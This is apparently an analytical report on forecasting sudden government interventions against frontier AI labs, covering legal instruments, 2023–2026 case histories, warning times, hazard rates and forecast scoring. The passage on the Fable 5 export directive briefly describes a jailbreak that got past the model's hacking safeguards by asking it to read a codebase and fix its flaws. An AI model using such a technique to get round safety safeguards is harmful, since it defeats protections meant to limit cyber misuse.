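# Forecasting abrupt state interventions in frontier AI development

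## What is an abrupt state intervention, and what does it mean to forecast one?

An abrupt state intervention is a government action that restricts, compels or takes over a firm's activity with little or no formal notice. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This report covers interventions in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. To forecast an intervention is to put a probability on it beforehand, in terms precise enough that the forecast can be checked later.

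Several groups already try to do something similar. Political risk analysts study the chance that government actions or political events will damage a business. Economists use event studies to look for the effect of such news on share prices. Forecasters assign probabilities to policy outcomes in tournaments and prediction markets.

Legislation is easier to forecast because it moves in public stages. A forecaster can follow a bill's text, sponsors, committee, votes in two chambers and signature. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the US government needed an act of Congress to push the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei out of its contractors' systems. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.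 In June the Commerce Department pursued much the same goal with one letter.

### The instruments, and the notice each one carries

An export control directive forbids giving a technology to foreign persons without a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these orders. It can publish a rule or use a confidential "is informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The June order was such a letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, the regulation 15 CFR § 744.22, lets BIS impose a licence requirement "individually by specific notice" where it sees an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in China, Russia and certain other countries. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls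 on emerging technology.

This power requires almost no notice. Congress exempted most export control work from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to propose a rule, take comments and defend it in court (US Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a licence requirement sent by letter takes effect immediately.

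The power may not cover a chatbot. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The regulation also concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four representatives asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act attaches to emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. Officials went ahead despite the weak legal basis, so forecasters should probably not give legal weakness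 too much weight when estimating whether an action will happen. It matters more for how long the action lasts.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom covered exports need a licence, so it threatens a Chinese lab that buys American chips far more than an American lab. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Under BIS rules, the committee needs only a reasonable belief that a party poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy interests. Once listed, a firm can ask in writing to be removed. One batch of changes took effect on 12 September 2025, four days before its scheduled publication in the Federal Register (BIS, 2025).

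A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government work. Two statutes allow it, and they differ a lot on notice:

- Section 3252 of Title 10, the US Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, belongs to the Pentagon. The Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Nothing in the section obliges the Secretary to tell the company first.
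- Section 4713 of Title 41, the US Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, covers executive agencies generally. The company gets notice and 30 days to argue back, unless the head of the agency finds an urgent national security interest. Then the notice can wait.

The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. In its brief on the section 4713 designation, Anthropic (2026) says the determination was dated 3 March but the company received it on 19 March, so a formal 30-day right does not guarantee 30 days of warning.

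A federal judge has since raised the legal minimum for notice, at least for American firms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the section 3252 designation, because the government had shown no urgency. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may often skip this step with foreign actors or in a real emergency. The section 4713 designation was still before an appeals court in early September, where the government argued that the August ruling does not affect it, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

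Governments can also compel a firm to supply them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Such an order can go straight to the firm, without any public step beforehand. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic to get Claude without the company's limits on its use.

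In Europe, a privacy regulator can block a single product. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. In urgent cases, Article 66 lets it impose measures immediately, for up to three months, before regulators in other countries give their views. Italy's regulator stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, with immediate effect.

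Outright seizure has the weakest basis in American law. President Truman announced the seizure of the nation's steel mills on the evening of 8 April 1952, hours before a strike, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authorization from Congress. The state can also acquire ownership by agreement, and no statute sets a notice period for such deals. In August 2025, for example, Intel agreed to let the US government take about a tenth of its shares.

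A government can also make an informal request that a firm feels unable to refuse, which needs no legal power and leaves little trace. In Rozenshtein's summary of an account of the June events by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in the model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the letter followed after Anthropic refused. Had Anthropic agreed, the model might have gone offline without an order and perhaps without any public record. A count of published orders therefore partly reflects requests that firms refused and misses those they accepted, and nobody knows how many they accepted.

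### Whether, when, in what form, for how long

"Will the government act against a frontier lab?" combines four questions, and a forecaster can be right on one and badly wrong on another.

A forecast of state action depends on what counts as an action and over what period. Forecasters specify both in resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends in yes or no. The June order shows why the wording matters. It barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Read literally, the question "Will the US government order a lab to withdraw a model from all users?" would be answered no, even though no customer could use the models.

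The timing question is about warning time, which runs from the first public sign that officials are considering a specific action to the action itself. Warning time is separate from legal notice, because press coverage may alert a firm months ahead even if it has no right to notice, and a firm entitled to 30 days' notice may get no warning. Interventions also tend to cluster around events. Commerce sent its June letter shortly after Anthropic released the models, and the February ban came on the day a Pentagon deadline ran out.

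Even when an intervention looks close, its form can be uncertain. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. A forecaster who put 60% on "the Pentagon will act" still had to divide that 60% between two nearly opposite actions, excluding the company and forcing it to supply the government. Putting all of it on the Defense Production Act would have been a mistake.

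Interventions also differ in how long they last. The section 3252 designation was formally permanent, but a judge suspended it on 26 March, about three weeks after it took effect. Commerce revoked the June directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Entity List entries are designed to last longer, because under the Export Administration Regulations the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. The type of instrument therefore gives some indication of how long an intervention will last, though the formal term of an order may give very little.

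### Base rates and hazard rates

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often the event happened in a set of past cases they treat as comparable. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that set, called the reference class. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported use of the supply chain statutes before 2026, an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, and no known case against an American company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A forecaster who counted only earlier interventions against American AI labs would therefore have found none and wrongly forecast a probability of zero.

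A wider reference class helps, up to a point. Just Security describes "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would make the June letter a familiar tool applied to a new product. But a class of chip exporters will also mislead, because selling hardware to China is quite different from running a chatbot for the public. The letters are also confidential, so no outsider has a full count.

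For events that can come at any time, a hazard rate is more convenient than a yearly percentage. It is the expected number of events per unit of time, such as per lab per year, and it carries the symbol λ. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one event within time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

In a very short interval, the chance of no intervention is one minus λ times the interval's length. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals up to time t gives e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one intervention by then is 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab faces an average of 0.5 interventions a year. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12%, within three months, 39% within a year and 63% within two years. The one-year figure is below 50% because some years would bring more than one intervention and others none. Rates for separate labs add up,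 so five labs at 0.1 a year each have a combined rate of 0.5.

The formula assumes that the rate holds steady and that one event does not bring on another. The Entity List is a good test of both assumptions because its additions are counted. BIS added 82 names in two batches in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, then none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). At the rate of the last ten months of 2025, when BIS added 143 names, the formula predicts about 86 names for the first half of 2026, with practically no chance of zero.

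But names are added in batches. If September and October each count as one batch, there were four batches in ten months, so the expected number over the next six months is 2.4 and the chance of none is e^(−2.4), about 9%. The same record therefore makes a six-month halt look either impossible or merely unlikely, depending on whether the forecaster counts names or batches. It is also quite possible that the rate itself fell because policy changed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) describes the halt as a sharp break with years of American strategy, and a formula fitted to 2025 data could not have predicted such a change.

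### Why rare events are hard to score

A good forecaster should be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. The common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

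Suppose one of ten questions resolves yes. A forecaster who answers 10% every time loses 0.01 on each of the nine noes and 0.81 on the yes, for a total of 0.90 and an average of 0.09. A forecaster who answers 0% every time loses nothing on the noes and 1 on the yes, for an average of 0.10. The two scores are almost the same, even though only the second forecaster called an event impossible that then happened.

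This holds beyond the example. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every forecast, so forecasting zero adds an average penalty of p², which is 0.01 when the true chance is 10% and 0.0001 when it is 1%. The rarer the event, the smaller the penalty for ruling it out. Luck can easily hide a penalty of that size. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who forecast 0% for each gets a perfect score.

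The logarithmic score is harsher. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. These are the averages for the same ten questions:

| Answer to every question | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single yes gives the 0% forecaster an infinitely bad score, whatever the other nine answers were. The 1% forecaster's logarithmic score is also nearly 50% worse than the 10% forecaster's, although their Brier scores differ by less than 10%.

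The 10% forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but gives no hint of which one would end in yes, which is what a lab or its customers would want to know. Someone who put 55% on that question and 5% on each of the others would have an average Brier score of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the 10% forecaster. But the score depends heavily on the single yes, which accounts for 0.81 of the 10% forecaster's Brier total of 0.90 and 2.30 of the logarithmic total of 3.25. Under either rule, it is hard to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one when the record includes only one or two interventions.

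## What have governments done to frontier AI developers, and how much warning was there?

Governments acted abruptly against AI developers, or against a deal or chip important to those developers, at least ten times between March 2023 and December 2026. Warning time ranged from zero to roughly 110 days.

Those figures depend on what counts as the first public sign. An official inquiry into a product counts, since a block is one of the normal results, but news of a quarrel doesn't, because companies and governments quarrel often and usually nothing follows. The figures slightly overstate the warning most forecasters would have had, because they would not have seen every early report.

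### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every limit on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the clause be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

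A forecaster who looked only at the procurement record would have seen Anthropic as a favoured contractor, with none of the usual signs of a supplier in trouble. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth had announced one on social media.

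Press reports gave more warning. Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (2026) made the dispute public on 29 January. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was considering ending the relationship. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published a day later, appears to be the earliest report of the possible designation. A senior Pentagon official said that Hegseth was "close" to making it and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price". A source told the same reporters that defence officials had welcomed the chance to pick a public fight.

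Hegseth delivered the 24 February ultimatum to Amodei in person, threatening to exclude Anthropic or compel it to supply Claude. The deadline was 5pm on Friday 27 February, and he said he would also keep Anthropic from working with other agencies. That week the Pentagon asked defence contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, according to CFR's *Anthropic and Pentagon Clash*. This request was probably the best single clue that exclusion was the real threat, because officials who planned to compel Anthropic to supply Claude would have had little reason to ask contractors how hard it would be to remove.

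Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how widely the military already used Claude and said the company could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

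Sources differ on whether the formal designation came on 4 or 5 March because they date different steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, as Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, and O'Brien and Toropin (2026) quoted its statement that day in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Anthropic did not receive the full section 4713 determination, which gave the reasons for the decision, until 19 March.

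The designation was also narrower than the announcement. Hegseth's post had barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, while the letter, in Amodei's reading, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A forecasting question on whether the Pentagon would "ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic" might have resolved yes on 27 February and no on 4 March.

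The designation therefore came with 11 days' warning, from the report of 16 February to the announcement of 27 February, or 15 days to the formal determination. The announcement came 29 days after the first report of the dispute and three days after the ultimatum. Private signals in the final days were misleading, and someone with inside knowledge of the talks might reasonably have forecast a deal. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

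### What each side argued, and how the courts split

Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's insistence on limits beyond those set by law had raised the risk. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

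Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any new version has to be a complete replacement that the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

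The company sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges to a section 4713 designation to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges to a section 3252 designation start in a trial court. The two courts then reached opposite decisions on much the same facts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the presidential ban, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as its only reason for singling the company out. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech. Part of the evidence was the inconsistency of the government's actions. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called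 it a danger, and Michael kept negotiating afterwards. Lin also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case ran. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the military's interest in not being forced to keep an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict. They did not decide who was right, described the legal questions as novel and difficult, and put the case on a fast schedule.

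The same three judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes both opinions. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not settle the matter, because its training shapes each new version of Claude. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

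Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible, because the statutes define the risk differently and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. For warning time, the September ruling matters more than the August one. Lin had held that the Constitution required notice before the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need for speed let the Pentagon give notice and hear Anthropic afterwards. It also held that any breach of the statute's own notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic was later heard and lost, with Hegseth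 rejecting its request for reconsideration on 3 June. An official who wants to act within days now has a statute with a broad definition and an appeals court ruling that excuses late notice. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

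On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small reference class, but they are the right kind of evidence for the question.

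Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, before announcing it on 7 April. By the middle of the month, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. One agency can favour a lab while another bans it, so good relations with part of the government are weak evidence that a lab is safe from intervention.

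### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The June intervention came with much less public warning. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony less than two weeks before because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

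On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block misuse of its hacking abilities. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the export control directive, which banned access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the method had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government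 and others before the launch. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

Outside observers disagreed about the motive for the directive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw it as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, and others as a consequence of Anthropic's own warnings about how dangerous Mythos was. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether it was a campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If the motive was punishment, the directive is mostly evidence about the risk to Anthropic, but if it was caution, any lab that releases a model with strong hacking abilities faces a similar risk.

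The way the directive ended fits the caution reading somewhat better, though it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June Commerce let it redeploy Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the Amazon researchers' technique. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had also accepted a set of security commitments. Bove (2026) reported Lutnick as saying that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Access returned from 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

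The public had zero days' warning, though Sacks's account of an earlier request implies that Anthropic had some private warning. Outsiders had only the launch, three days earlier, to go on. The executive order of 2 June was misleading, because anyone who took it as a statement of intent would have lowered their odds of a compulsory recall, and one happened ten days later. However, the order did not address the export control powers that Commerce already had.

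### GPT-5.6 and the intervention without an order

The US government put milder pressure on OpenAI in the same month, June, when it asked the company to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. In July, the press reported that the government was controlling who got access. Such requests often have no public date, so nobody can measure their warning time in the same way.

GPT-5.6 still belongs in the record because it counts against treating the June directive in the Fable 5 case purely as a feud with Anthropic. The government intervened in the release of new models from two frontier labs within weeks, and only one of the labs had a public quarrel with the administration.

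### Europe and Asia: blocks on chatbots

The earliest case was in Italy. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. On 31 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, effective immediately. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, told users too little about it and did not check their ages. OpenAI said it believed it complied with European privacy law, but it cut off Italian users. It restored service on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data and adding an age check and a way for people to object to that use.

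There had been no public sign that a block was coming, but there was a precedent. Eight weeks earlier, the Garante had used the same power against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly over risks to children. Replika's maker was a small company, and few people following OpenAI would have had a reason to notice.

The pattern was easier to see by January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante publicly asked DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just become famous for a cheap and capable model, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. It quickly replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this completely insufficient and blocked the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January. As with the Pentagon's deadline, the official timetable was a poor guide to when the action would come, because a firm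 refusal ended the wait.

South Korea's privacy regulator took longer to act on DeepSeek. It sent the company questions on 31 January 2025, and new downloads stopped 15 days later, on the evening of 15 February. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and accepted the suspension. Existing users could keep using the app, and downloads resumed in late April.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation on 3 January and sent notices to X and xAI that month. The companies limited image generation to paying users, but the regulator was not satisfied and blocked Grok on 11 January, eight days after the first warning. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added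 further safeguards, and Indonesia followed at the start of February.

The blocks on ChatGPT and Grok were short for much the same reason as the June directive was. The regulator wanted a specific change that the company could make, and the company made it. DeepSeek disputed the Garante's authority altogether, and the Garante set no end date for its block.

### China's labs, from both sides

Chinese labs face abrupt action from Washington as well as Beijing. On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers, to the Entity List, saying its research helped modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. No public report appears to have named the company as a target beforehand, which would put the warning time at zero. Zhipu was still on the list when it went public in Hong Kong a year later.

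Beijing's own actions are often harder to date. In March 2025, news reports described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees, and the company was apparently holding their passports. No published order set out the restrictions. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Outsiders learned of both measures only after they had begun, so any count of Chinese interventions is almost certainly too low.

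The clearest Chinese case is Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in late December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with its rules on technology exports and investment abroad. Meta said the deal was lawful. Reports emerged in March that Chinese authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and in late April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The ministry's announcement came about 110 days before the prohibition, the longest warning in the record. Many people had treated the deal as finished because Meta had already begun to absorb the company, but the announcement was a better guide to the outcome than the deal's progress.

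### Nvidia's H20 chip, one step removed

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within American limits on exports to China. Labs there used it to run their models, so action against the chip affected them indirectly. At the end of January 2025 the press reported that Trump administration officials were discussing restrictions on the H20, and senators from both parties soon called for restrictions.

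On 9 April 2025, 70 days after the first reports, the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The same day, NPR reported that the White House had dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

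Ten weeks is a lot of warning, but the warning had lost much of its value by the end. A forecaster who updated on the news would have raised the probability in February and cut it sharply on 9 April, the day the government acted. The six days between the private letter and the public filing also make scoring harder, because someone who forecast "no new H20 licence requirement" on 12 April was already wrong and had no way of knowing it.

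### Which actions followed a public threat?

The clearest public threat came in the Pentagon case, where officials told reporters which penalty they were considering and then imposed it. In five other cases, the authority that acted had made no such threat, but there was an open inquiry or leaked deliberation: DeepSeek in Italy and in South Korea, Grok in Malaysia, Manus, and the H20. The ChatGPT block, the listing of Zhipu, and the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came without any public sign.

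The government's goal probably explains much of the difference in warning. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to sign a contract term, and a threat is useful in a negotiation only if the other side hears it. Publicity added pressure. The Garante in 2023 and Commerce in June 2026 were each reacting to a newly discovered flaw in a product already in use, so they had less reason to announce an action in advance. Advance notice of an Entity List listing would defeat its purpose, because the target could stock up on chips. By that reasoning, disputes over terms should come with days or weeks of public warning, and safety scares with almost none.

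This explanation is weaker if Sacks is right that the government privately made a demand of Anthropic in June. The difference between 11 days of warning and none might then depend on whether anybody talked to a reporter. Pentagon officials plainly wanted to, and Commerce officials apparently did not.

Sudden government actions that came without a public threat still tended to follow a visible event. The ChatGPT block came 11 days after the data leak, and the June directive came three days after a launch. Launches and leaks help forecasters decide when to pay attention, but they are common, and most lead to no government action.

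The median warning time was eight days in the nine of ten cases where it can be counted. It would be unwise to rely on that figure, because the cases come from six authorities in five countries and better-hidden interventions are missing. The cases were also selected by starting from actions and looking back for warnings, whereas a forecaster starts from a warning and wants to know whether an action will follow. Threats that were never carried out are therefore just as relevant to a forecast. On 24 February Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures, and he carried out one.

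| Case | First public sign | Explicit public threat | Action | End or present state | Warning time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | None; data leak on 20 March 2023 | None | Block on data processing, 31 March 2023 | Service back on 28 April 2023 | 0 |
| Zhipu, United States | None | None | Entity List, 15 January 2025 | Still listed a year later | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Questions from regulator, 28 January 2025 | None | Block on data processing, 30 January 2025 | No end date set | 2 |
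| DeepSeek, South Korea | Questions from regulator, 31 January 2025 | None | Halt to new downloads, 15 February 2025 | Downloads back in late April 2025 | 15 |
| Nvidia H20, United States | Press reports, late January 2025 | None; calls from senators | Licence requirement, 9 April 2025 | Promise of licences, July 2025 | 70 |
| Grok, Malaysia | Investigation, 3 January 2026 | None before the notices | Block, 11 January 2026 | Access back on 23 January 2026 | 8 |
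| Manus and Meta, China | Ministry review, 8 January 2026 | None | Ban on the acquisition, late April 2026 | Order to undo the deal | About 110 |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Report of planned designation, 16 February 2026 | 16 February; ultimatum on 24 February | Announcement on 27 February, formal designation on 3 March 2026 | Section 3252 designation unlawful; section 4713 designation upheld, rehearing request filed | 11 (15 to formal designation) |
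| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | None; launch on 9 June 2026 | None | Export control directive, 12 June 2026 | Controls lifted on 30 June, access back from 1 July | 0 |
| GPT-5.6, United States | The request itself, June 2026 | None known | Request to stagger release; reported control over access in July | No formal order to lift | Not countable |

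## Can political risk analysis tell which firms a government will act against?

Political risk analysts can rank countries by risk fairly well over several years. They are much worse at identifying which firms a government will act against, and almost none of their tools predicts when it will act.

Political risk analysis developed to serve companies that invest abroad. By 1980 a manager could subscribe to yearly reports on the politics of foreign countries for $500 to $1,500, or pay up to $40,000 for a study of one investment, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). The first index was Frederick Haner's Business Environmental Risk Index (BERI), and rival providers were already quick to criticise one another.

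Political losses are common enough to sustain demand for political risk analysis. *The Impact of Political Risk Losses* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a survey in which 51% of multinationals had lost money on foreign investments for political reasons between 2020 and 2025. Government interference with ownership caused the largest average loss, $19.8 million. Howden's *Stepping up* (2025), which describes the same survey, reports that 6% of companies had lost more than $100 million and a few had lost over ten times what they invested. Howden is an insurance broker, so it has a reason to make such losses look frequent. Its survey also leaves out anything a company lost to its own government.

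### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon gave the classic account of why a government turns on a company it once welcomed. He called it the obsolescing bargain.

Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and will then earn $200 million a year above its running costs. Before construction the company can walk away, so the government has to offer terms that will repay the billion. After construction the company can't recover that money by leaving. It is better off keeping $20 million a year than abandoning the site for nothing, so the government can demand most of the rest. The company's position weakens further if the state learns to run the mine itself or finds a cheaper operator.

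A government can demand less than the whole mine. *Denying temptation to grab*, a chapter on foreign investment in natural resources, treats sharp tax rises and some rules on pay as partial expropriation. It adds that a company that fears such moves may change its whole investment strategy in advance.

Stephen Kobrin, who studied political risk for multinationals, counted acts of expropriation in developing countries. He defined one act as the forced sale or surrender of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so a government that took over forty banks in a single year counts once. His data originally covered 1960 to 1979. The annual count peaked in the mid-1970s and had fallen steeply by the end of the decade. The series, since extended to 1985, contains 598 acts in 79 countries.

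Just 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries carried out 374 of those acts, or about 62%. A forecaster in 1970 who looked only at which governments had acted this way before would probably have done quite well. The Italian regulator has also acted repeatedly, against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

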